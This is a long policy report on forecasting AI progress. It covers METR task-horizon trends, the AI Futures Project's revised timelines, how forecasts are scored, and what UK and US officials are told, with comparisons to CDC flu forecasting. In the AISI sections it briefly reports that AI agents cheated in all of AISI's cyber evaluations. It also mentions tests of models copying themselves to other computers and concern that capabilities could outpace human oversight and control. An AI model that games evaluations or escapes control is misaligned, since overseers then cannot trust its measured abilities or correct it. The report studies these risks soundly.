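When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to its list on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR does not test every leading model, and several, including GPT-5.5, had no published horizon when it last updated the list. A forecast of "the longest horizon METR will report" therefore depends partly on which models METR will have tested.

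On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tests include more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, though METR again had to estimate how long people would take on the longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, after a period in which horizons had doubled about every four months. But when METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single trend line would hide this difference between coding and judgement.

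### The AI Futures Project's updates

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group thought 2027 was the most likely year, but its median dates were somewhat later. Readers often mistook the title for the group's central forecast.

The group has since changed its forecasts several times:

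| Date | Main change in method or evidence | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | New forecasting model | Full coding automation three to five years later than in the old model |
| 2 April 2026 | New METR version and AI models, faster assumed growth, lower bar for automation | Daniel Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
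| 16 August 2026 | Two more ways to predict automation | Slightly earlier |
| 10 November 2026 | METR's report on Anthropic, and a different main milestone | An AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, probably in 2027 |

The April and August forecasts concern the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition is clearer than "AI can do software engineering", but companies may never face that choice, so it would be hard to tell whether the forecasts were right.

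The December change came from replacing one model with another. It would be a mistake to read it as evidence that AI progress had slowed by several years. The April change is harder to interpret because it combined new evidence with new assumptions. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave four reasons:

- They switched to METR's version 1.1, which changed the measurements of existing models.
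- They added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, which were new data.
- They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. They credited the new version, the new models and further analysis, without giving each one's share.
- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

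In a rough calculation, changing the target horizon and the doubling time moves the forecast by two years. The record 80% horizon in April was 1.5 hours. If a working year is 2,000 hours, a three-year horizon is 12 doublings away and a one-year horizon is 10.4. Reaching the three-year horizon takes 66 months at 5.5 months per doubling, while reaching the one-year horizon takes 42 months at 4 months per doubling. The shorter target accounts for six to nine months of the 24-month difference, depending on which change comes first, and the faster doubling accounts for the rest. The calculation gives later dates than the group's own forecasts because it leaves out AI speeding up AI research.

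### What a rule fixed in advance would have required

The group could have announced in December that it would keep the three-year bar and recalculate the doubling time every quarter from METR's results since 2024. With the version 1.1 estimate of 89 days, the same rough calculation would have given about 35 months. With results since 2023, which give a doubling time of 131 days, it would have given about 51 months. The rule could therefore have moved the forecast by more or less than Kokotajlo's revised assumptions did. The group would still have had to choose the starting year, but it would have done so before knowing which choice would give the earlier date.

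The rule would also have had to cover changes in the test. One way is to publish the forecast under both METR versions for a quarter or two, so that readers can see how much of the change came from the new tasks. METR did part of this when it re-estimated 14 models under the new version. Kokotajlo could still have lowered the threshold if he changed his mind because of Opus 4.6, but he would have had to publish that as a separate revision, alongside the forecast under the old threshold.

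In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in using time horizons, because nobody knew what task length would correspond to full automation. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their engineers. The second method projects the extra speed engineers gain from AI, which is 1 if they work twice as fast and 19 if they work 20 times as fast. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that engineers currently work twice as fast, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that engineers will work 20 times as fast at full automation. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which points to May 2028.

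This calculation requires no guess about the final task length, but its starting value is uncertain. Kokotajlo used 1.04 as a rough lower bound, from a METR study that probably underestimated the effect, while Anthropic employees' estimates averaged 4. The result is 44 months with a starting value of 1.04 and 13 months with a starting value of 4.

The group had "tentatively" planned quarterly updates. The second was late because of other work, and the November one was early because the group considered the news urgent. In that update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had put the chance of such a large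 speed-up by November below 4%.

This was mostly a response to new evidence. The group kept its existing model and selected the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. Half of them reached the new milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, by February 2027. When the group also required the futures to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, that date moved later because this ruled out some of the fastest-growing futures. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

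A rule could have required such an update whenever an observation fell in the most extreme 5% of the forecast. The November result would have met that condition. But the rule would also have required a new forecast for the Automated Coder, so that readers could compare it with August's. Moving the main forecast to a different milestone makes the series harder to follow.

The evidence was also weaker than a measured outcome. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall acceleration were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders could not check the number that had moved the forecasts most. The new forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If somebody does, a missed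 date will not show that the forecasters were wrong.

The AI Futures Project publicly grades its own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to 75%. The original estimate depended on how they combined the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They explained why they preferred the lower figures, which were less favorable to their scenario, but they could have avoided the choice by announcing a method when they published the scenario.

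### Scoring a forecast against the trend

A forecast of METR's horizon could use the same weighted interval score as FluSight. Measuring the error in log2 hours means that forecasting half the actual horizon costs as much at 2 hours as at 200. Suppose an invented forecaster predicts next year's longest 50% horizon, a trend line supplies the baseline, and the outcome is 64 hours, or 6 in log2 hours:

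| | Median | 50% interval | 95% interval | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 4 | 3.5–4.5 | 3–5.5 | 1.325 |
| Trend baseline | 4.5 | 4–5 | 3.5–6 | 0.825 |

The forecaster's median was 16 hours, two doublings too low, which contributes 1 to the score. The 50% interval is 1 doubling wide and misses by 1.5 doublings, so it contributes 0.25 × (1 + 4 × 1.5) = 1.75. The 95% interval is 2.5 doublings wide and misses by 0.5, so it contributes 0.025 × (2.5 + 40 × 0.5) = 0.5625. Dividing the total of 3.3125 by 2.5 gives a score of 1.325.

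The trend line was also too low, with a median of about 23 hours, but its 95% interval just included the outcome. The three parts of its WIS are 0.75, 1.25 and 0.0625, which give 0.825. The relative WIS is 1.325 ÷ 0.825 = 1.61, so the forecaster's score was 61% worse than the trend line's.

Measurement error could change these scores a lot. ErnestScribbler found that one plausible kind of error in the human times could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the true horizon were 28 hours instead of 64, the forecaster would score 0.40 and the trend 0.18. The trend would still score better, but the forecaster's score would be less than a third of its score at 64 hours. Comparing forecasters with a baseline on the same question is therefore safer than judging them by their scores alone.

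One real forecast came close to this format. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, well above her original 80th percentile. If she is now right, a forecast based on the long-run trend would have done even worse than her January median.

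She also doubted that METR could build tasks by December that could measure such a horizon. She questioned whether the idea still made sense for projects lasting weeks, because people can divide them into smaller tasks and work on them in parallel. If METR can't produce a reliable number, nobody can properly score the percentiles in the January forecast.

### When the trend breaks

Trend lines fail when the rate of progress changes. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training, and OpenAI used its own code as the text. METR calculated from these data, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Extending the earlier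 trend would have predicted about a seventh of the improvement. The usual scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training data, would have suggested a slowdown. However, task horizons need not grow seven times faster because loss falls seven times faster.

Epoch AI found an earlier break in the trend when it tested four measures of AI capability. Most accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. One measure, based on a coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, did not accelerate, possibly because companies had not focused their recent training on that kind of test. An acceleration in one measure is therefore weak evidence that every ability is improving faster.

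Forecasters can also err by expecting a break from the trend too soon. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonably strong arguments that METR's time horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but it was a little over two hours. Progress that year had been perhaps 50% faster than the long-run rate, without a large jump. By October 2026, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reported that forecasters had made the opposite error of underestimating progress, as he had in his own estimates of what a continued trend would mean for the end of 2026.

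A benchmark can also stop being useful while the trend continues. SWE-bench Verified, once a leading coding test, asks AI systems to fix real problems in open-source software and checks the results with automated tests. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the automated tests it examined rejected correct solutions. A month later, a study listed in METR's *Notes* found that the projects' maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI solutions that passed. The score could therefore understate or overstate AI's coding ability, and a forecaster could predict it perfectly without learning much about how useful AI was to programmers.

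In its February progress report, METR (2026) described its expanded task set as "now nearly saturated", only weeks after releasing it. Replacing the tasks lets forecasting continue, but the new results can't be compared with the old ones unless enough models are tested on both sets.

Even an accurate forecast of METR's horizon may be a poor guide to work inside companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is unsurprising, since METR's tasks are self-contained and office work is messier, and Naam used estimates derived from another index, not horizons that METR had measured. It is harder to dismiss his finding that OpenAI's internal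 horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, although four months is a short time to judge a trend.

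## What governments are told about future AI capabilities

The AI forecasts described so far came from private research groups and individuals. Governments employ their own specialists to study the most capable models, but these specialists mostly report what the models can do now. When they write about the future, they tend to say that something "could" happen, and nobody can score such a statement for accuracy.

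### Britain's trends report and its letter to the prime minister

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside a government department, has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023. For two years it shared its results mainly with officials and AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 it released a public summary, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

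The summary tracks the best result so far in several fields. In late 2023, models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they did so more than 40% of the time. The success rate on tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete half the time, a measure borrowed from METR, was doubling roughly every eight months.

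AISI warns that the summary "should not be read as a forecast", but an official who learns that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can manage doubles every eight months will probably extrapolate. Models could manage tasks of just over an hour in mid-2025, so two doublings would bring them to about four hours by autumn 2026. If the doubling time were four months, they would reach about 16 hours by then.

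In May 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the doubling time had shortened to a few months and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. This did not contradict its first estimate of eight months, which AISI had called an upper bound without indicating how much faster progress might be. A prediction interval would have given officials a range to prepare for, and AISI could have checked that range five months later.

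Outsiders would have trouble scoring forecasts of AISI's results. The institute does not name the models in its summary, and it keeps the details of its most dangerous tests secret to prevent misuse. Its results also depend on how it runs the tests. In mid-2026 it showed that letting AI agents use more computing power changed both their measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. It also found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities. A forecaster would need to know beforehand how much computing power AISI would allow and how it would count a pass obtained by cheating.

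AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions, but its list of publications showed no second edition by 26 October 2026. AISI had published many assessments of single models by then. Officials can learn about a new model sooner from these than from an annual report, but the assessments are harder to combine into a trend.

The AI Security Institute's most prominent statement about the future came in a four-page letter from its directors on 29 November 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read two passages to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In one passage, the directors said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. In the other,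 they described how far AI would go in building its own successors as "highly uncertain".

Neither passage gives a probability or a date. The directors' judgement, like the CDC's warning that Omicron infections "could exceed previous peaks", would not be wrong if the feared outcome never happened. The letter still affected policy, because Burnham cited it when he announced four principles for international talks on AI. He also told the committee that the prospect of AI improving itself without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". If AISI had published a probability for this every quarter, the committee could have seen how much the estimate had risen.

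The directors had a reasonable case for using words instead of a number. A number might have drawn more attention than the evidence justified, and there are few past cases to estimate one from. But a prime minister deciding how urgently to act still has to guess whether "could" means a 10% or a 60% chance. The letter does state the uncertainty openly, and the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the day after the letter, notes that progress could slow as well as speed up.

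### What US officials receive

The nearest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. Its assignments include testing models for national security risks and comparing American AI with foreign systems. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed leading American models. In October, AISI referred to a partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI under a new name.

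CAISI is small for such a broad job. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts CAISI's staff at 20 to 30 and its total funding since 2024 at $30 million, compared with more than $330 million for the British institute. The CDC's forecasting centre started with $200 million and expected to employ about 100 people. CAISI would probably need more staff to run a forecasting service as well as its tests.

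Other agencies test models in secret. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) gave several departments 60 days from 2 June to develop a classified process for measuring AI's advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses this process to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers, but the order does not require them to publish anything, forecast future models or score past judgements.

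The order also told officials to design a voluntary scheme through which companies can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Early access lets officials test the model instead of forecasting what it will do. A month may be enough to repair some software before criminals can use the model, but it is too short for anything that requires new staff, legislation or a budget.

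The order covers only part of what AI can do. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) describes it as, on its face, a cybersecurity measure. An official who wanted to know when AI might automate scientific research or office work would need another source.

Members of Congress sometimes hear a probability. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a subcommittee that companies were trying to automate the whole process of AI research, and that he "would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028". This is much clearer than saying it "could" happen, though the senators and the witness would also need to agree on what observation would show that the whole process was automated.

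Legislators cannot tell from this one figure whether Kokotajlo forecasts well, because a 50% forecast scores the same whether or not the event happens. To judge a witness, they would need many forecasts, including the latest ones. Kokotajlo's group revised its forecasts less than six weeks after the September hearing, and a senator who had only the testimony on file would have had to find the revision on their own.

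### A report for many governments

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises research for many governments. AISI coordinated the interim version of May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The 2026 edition describes three plausible courses for AI progress up to 2030, in which it slows or levels off, continues at its current rate, or accelerates dramatically. The report gives no probabilities for these courses, and almost any outcome would match one of them. They resemble the CDC's scenario projections and can help a government check whether its plans would work in each case, but they can't help it decide which case deserves the most money.

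| What officials receive | Forecast or measurement | Probabilities | Schedule | Scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI trends report | Measurement | No | Regular editions planned | No |
| AISI letter to the prime minister | Forecast in words | None in the passages Burnham read | Single letter | No |
| CAISI evaluations | Measurement | No | As models appear | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Mostly a review of evidence, with possible courses to 2030 | None for those courses | About once a year | No |
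| Assessments under Order 14409 | Measurement of cyber capabilities | None required | No dates in the order | Not required |
| Kokotajlo's Senate testimony | Forecast | Yes | Single hearing | No arrangement |

Officials can also read the public forecasts from LEAP, the monthly expert panel.

### Proposals for better warning

Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments should systematically measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. At the time, officials relied heavily on companies and academics for such information. AISI and CAISI now do some of this measurement. A forecast of AI capabilities can be checked only if somebody measures those capabilities.

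The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues that a small office tracking the computing power behind AI could have foreseen the shortage of electricity for data centres years earlier by extrapolating trends. It proposes turning CAISI into a "frontier analysis unit" that would receive voluntary, confidential reports from companies and send senior officials a quarterly report with a classified annex. Congress would give CAISI $50–100 million a year.

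The electricity example is good, but the analysts chose it after the shortage had appeared. They do not count the straight-line trends that failed to continue, and a trend line's forecast also depends on where the line starts, as it does with METR's data. An office that had published its forecasts beforehand could show how often trends had continued as it predicted, but the proposal does not ask for probabilities or scores in the quarterly report.

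*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy fellow's paper from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes an enlarged centre called CAISI+. It would cost $155–275 million initially and then $67–155 million a year. The centre would test models for dangerous capabilities and send emergency warnings directly to the president and the National Security Council. Its director could add threat assessments to the president's daily intelligence briefing and call urgent meetings of senior officials.

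This plan includes more checks on the centre's work than the America First proposal. The centre would report to Congress every year on its performance, the Government Accountability Office would review it after three years, and the National Academies would examine its scientific rigour. But the plan does not include scored forecasts, and without them reviewers would struggle to judge the centre's warnings. If the centre warned of an AI-assisted attack and none followed, the warning might have been a false alarm, or it might have prompted defences that prevented the attack. If each warning came with a probability, reviewers still could not tell which had happened in a single case, but over many warnings they could see whether the centre usually exaggerated the danger.

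Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stronger legal powers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His outline includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government authority to block risky training. A risk assessment involves some judgement about the future, but a company could write one without making any forecast that others could later check.

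The European Union has come closer to requesting forecasts from companies. Developers that sign its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to sort the most serious risks into tiers and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. The code has no system for scoring these estimates, although the companies will eventually know how accurate they were.

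*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones, which is still the closest any of these proposals comes to requesting scored forecasts.

### Scored forecasting inside government

Governments have scored forecasts on subjects other than AI for years. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a four-year tournament in forecasting world events, which the Good Judgment Project won.

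US intelligence staff also had their own prediction market on a classified network, where they traded on world events. Goldstein and colleagues found that the Good Judgment Project's forecasts were more accurate than this market's, although the project's volunteers had no access to secrets. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin attributed part of the gap to the project's better method of combining forecasts. When its volunteers traded in a market too, they did about as well as the analysts. Even so, people often cite Goldstein and colleagues' result as proof that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts.

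Comparing the market with ordinary intelligence reports was harder, because analysts usually expressed likelihood in words. Stastny and Lehner (2018) asked readers to convert the reports' statements into probabilities, and found the market more accurate. The psychologist David Mandel replied that it was too soon to tell, since the readers' numbers might not match what the analysts had meant. Anyone grading AISI's letter in a few years would face the same problem.

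The classified market closed in 2020. For *Obstacles to harnessing analytic innovations in foreign policy analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed national security professionals to find out why such platforms had not become part of routine intelligence work. They identified three main barriers: bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probability estimates, and ignorance of what the platforms could do. Poor accuracy was not among them, so an AI forecasting service could be accurate and still go unused unless someone had the job of getting its results to officials, as some CFA staff do for outbreaks.

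A later public platform, INFER, asked a crowd to forecast developments in technology and security, including AI. It grew out of a Georgetown University project called Foretell, then moved to the University of Maryland in 2022 and later to the research organisation RAND. INFER ranked participants by comparing their Brier scores on the same questions. This ranking helps identify good forecasters, but an official would also need to know whether the combined forecast was more accurate than a simple rule, a comparison the CDC reports for flu.

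Britain opened Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform for government staff, in April 2020. The Economist reported a year later that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, using only public information. These figures show that many officials will make numerical forecasts if given a platform, but they do not cover how accurate the forecasts were or whether ministers used them.

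### What outsiders cannot see

Forecasters outside the leading labs know less about AI than forecasters outside the CDC know about flu. Hospitals report their admissions to a shared database, but AI companies decide when to disclose what their newest models can do. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an internal model. Axios reported in November 2026 that both OpenAI and Anthropic held models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*).

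An accurate forecast of AI progress can look wrong if it is judged only by released models. Suppose a company's best internal model is six months ahead of its best public one, and task horizons double every four months. The internal model's horizon would then be about 2.8 times as long. If the company never released that model, a forecasting question about public models would not count its progress. A question about all existing models would be closer to what governments want to know, but outsiders might be unable to resolve it.

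The gap matters more now that companies use their models to build the next ones. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observed that risks were emerging earlier, during development. Tests run just before a public release could miss them.

Britain cannot require companies to show it their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on the labs' goodwill and that its early access to models has been under threat. AISI does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

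US federal arrangements are mostly voluntary too. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give CAISI's parent agency access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every leading company. Executive Order 14409 rules out using its model-access provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models. One bill in Congress would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, but a company could still keep a model for its own use.

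On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's findings. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, described these steps as voluntary, though the accord left open the possibility of making them law. An auditor could learn a lot about unreleased models but may report it only to the company's board.

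As enacted, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to summarize for the state's emergency services office their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so they may inform officials but not outside forecasters.

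A company that allows an outside evaluation can still limit what others learn from it. Byrne raised this with Burnham at the November hearing, citing Anthropic's redactions to a recent outside evaluation. Burnham replied that he had been talking directly to leading labs, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought governments needed to intervene. His principles call for developers to disclose what they know about risks, report incidents quickly and accept checks by independent experts, who might work inside the labs. Britain plans to pursue these principles during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

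## Which outbreak practices carry over to AI, and which do not

A government that wanted AI forecasts it could check could copy three CDC practices: scoring forecasts in public, combining many of them into one, and fixing the dates of updates in advance. The CDC has already applied the FluSight design to other targets. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* lists later challenges for dengue, *Aedes* mosquitoes and severe West Nile virus disease. Health agencies can count all of these many times a year and in many places, but there is much less to count in AI.

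| Case | Target and horizon | Schedule | Baseline | Scoring, and who grades | Outcomes a year | Link to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FluSight | Flu admissions, up to four weeks | Weekly in season | Last week's number | WIS, by the CDC | 1,560 in 2025–26 | CDC messages, hospital planning |
| COVID-19 Forecast Hub | Deaths, cases and admissions, mostly up to four weeks | Weekly | Last week's number | WIS, by the hub's researchers | About 3,000 for deaths | Official CDC forecasts, state planning |
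| Respiratory season outlook | Winter peaks, one season | Each summer, with updates | None | Right or wrong, by the CDC | Four | Hospital and health department planning |
| CFA's outbreak advice | One outbreak, weeks to months | As outbreaks arise | None | No routine scoring | One per outbreak | White House briefings, vaccination in Chicago |
| 2022 tournament | AI benchmarks and risks, up to 2100 | Once | No change, and trend | Proper scores, by FRI | Four on AI in three years | None known |
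| LEAP | AI progress and effects, months to decades | Monthly, but about yearly for repeated questions | Past figures, unscored | Proper scores, by FRI | Few so far | Written for policymakers |
| AI Futures Project | Automation of coding and AI research, years | Roughly quarterly | None | Grades its own past predictions | None yet for main milestones | Senate testimony |
| AI Security Institute | Current abilities, and what "could" follow | Irregular | None | None | None | Letter to the prime minister |

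A model that entered every round of FluSight in 2025–26 could receive 5,616 scores. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026* sets 27 weekly deadlines, and the evaluation covered 52 places, with forecasts for four weeks each time. Because teams forecast the same week several times as it approaches, those scores cover only 1,560 separate outcomes, one for each place in each of 30 weeks. The figure for COVID-19 deaths assumes a full year of forecasts for the 58 places listed in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray 2022).

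The forecasts that got closest to a national leader are among the hardest to grade. The Omicron warning reached the White House and the AI Security Institute's letter reached the British prime minister, but neither included a probability. FluSight's forecasts can be graded against a thousand times as many outcomes, but there is much weaker evidence that they changed anyone's mind.

### Scoring, and how many outcomes it needs

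The CDC withdrew its COVID-19 case forecasts because scoring had shown they were failing. Scoring also showed that the flu ensemble's intervals were too narrow, and an outsider used a public archive to prove that one of FluSight's scoring rules was faulty. Public scoring also takes few resources, mostly an archive, a formula and someone to apply it.

The obvious objection is that AI produces too few outcomes for the scores to mean much. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% prediction intervals, so 10% of outcomes should fall outside them, and an official suspects that the true share is 20%. The number of independent outcomes needed to tell the difference is roughly:

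n = [(1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)]² ≈ 69

Testing a forecaster's calibration takes about 69 outcomes by a normal approximation, or nearly 80 by an exact calculation. With that many, the test has a 5% chance of wrongly faulting a calibrated forecaster (z = 1.645) and an 80% chance of catching one whose intervals miss a fifth of the time (z = 0.84). The 2022 tournament produced four AI outcomes in about three years, and at that rate 69 would take more than half a century.

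However, the number of outcomes needed depends heavily on the size of the error. It takes about 250 outcomes to tell whether 90% intervals miss 15% of the time rather than the expected 10%, but about eight would be enough if they missed half the time. Some of the worst failures so far have been about that large. During surges, for example, the COVID-19 hub's 95% intervals for cases missed more than half of outcomes. A short record can therefore be enough to identify a forecaster who is badly wrong, but not to tell a good one from a slightly better one.

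All these figures assume that outcomes are independent, but flu results in different states move together, and so do AI results on different tests. A standard correction divides the number of outcomes by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outcomes in each related group and ρ is the correlation within it. If ρ were 0.5, a flu season's 1,560 outcomes, in 30 weekly groups of 52, would be equivalent to 1,560 ÷ 26.5, or about 59 independent ones, slightly too few to detect intervals that miss twice as often as they should. The 0.5 is an assumption, and neighbouring weeks also resemble each other, so the real number could be lower. Flu still has a large advantage over AI, but a much smaller one than the ratio of 1,560 to four.

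An AI hub could get more outcomes by asking short-range questions and pooling several subjects. In the German forecasting project, Schienle found that most of the differences between the project's models and a simple baseline were statistically significant once the analysis included separate forecasts for each age group. A hub could similarly pool coding, mathematics, cybersecurity and biology, although results in all four would depend on the same few AI models.

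Pooling has limits. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, mentions that existing tests of forecasting skill include questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. Answers to thousands of these would be good evidence of general forecasting skill but weak evidence that someone understands AI progress. Short-range questions are also of limited use, because three months' warning is too little for an agency that needs to hire staff or change a law, and because they can't settle disputes about long-term risks, as the 2022 tournament showed.

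### Combining forecasts

The CDC's ensemble has been among the best flu forecasts in every season that Hines and colleagues reviewed, and nobody has reliably picked the best model beforehand. Picking the best forecaster would be no easier for AI. An agency that had looked at the 2022 tournament's AI results would have chosen the experts over the superforecasters because the experts had expected faster progress. By June 2026, the superforecasters expected faster progress on software tasks than the experts did.

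Averaging can't remove an error that all the forecasters share, as the tournament showed. It can also hide disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND, argues that "structured disagreement matters more than consensus", because officials need to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. A hub still needs a combined number to score, but it can publish the spread of forecasts and the main reasons for it beside that number.

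Adding more forecasters to an ensemble doesn't always improve it. Funk found that adding models helped in European COVID-19 data, but Metaculus got a different result in summer 2026 when it compared professional forecasters with AI forecasting bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12.08. The results may differ because most entrants to a disease hub are specialists, whereas anyone can enter a bot. An AI hub open to everyone would therefore need an entry test, such as a minimum score on a set of practice questions.

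Giving better forecasters more weight would be another remedy, but it has improved flu forecasts only modestly. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* compared equal weights with weights based on recent accuracy. In 2023–24, the best weighted ensemble had a WIS 9% lower than the equal-weight one for national forecasts and 6% lower for states and territories. In both cases, the weights were based on the previous six weeks of results. An AI hub should start with equal weights, because with quarterly outcomes it would need 18 months to collect six rounds of results, and by then many of the forecasters would have changed their methods.

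### Updates fixed in advance

A fixed schedule stops forecasters from choosing when to publish. It also lets officials compare forecasts over time, which is harder with the AI Futures Project's irregular updates and changing milestones. But important AI results arrive at any time of year. LEAP's forecast for a coding benchmark was out of date within weeks, and according to the RAND publication, annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy or society in the late 2020s.

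Updating forecasts on regular dates doesn't guarantee that forecasters will rethink them either. Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update October 2025* (2025) noted that the crowd's measles forecast for 2026 had been stable since July. That forecast soon proved far too low.

A hub could update its forecasts on fixed dates and also require an extra update after certain events, or triggers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests two triggers: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. A test could show whether the first had happened, but people would mostly disagree about the second because outsiders can't measure how much of a company's research AI has automated.

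Triggers based on the forecasts themselves would be easier to apply, but they can go off too often. Suppose a hub forecasts ten quantities with perfectly calibrated 90% intervals. If the results were independent, at least one would fall outside its interval in 65% of rounds by chance. Requiring at least three misses would cut false alarms to 7% of rounds.

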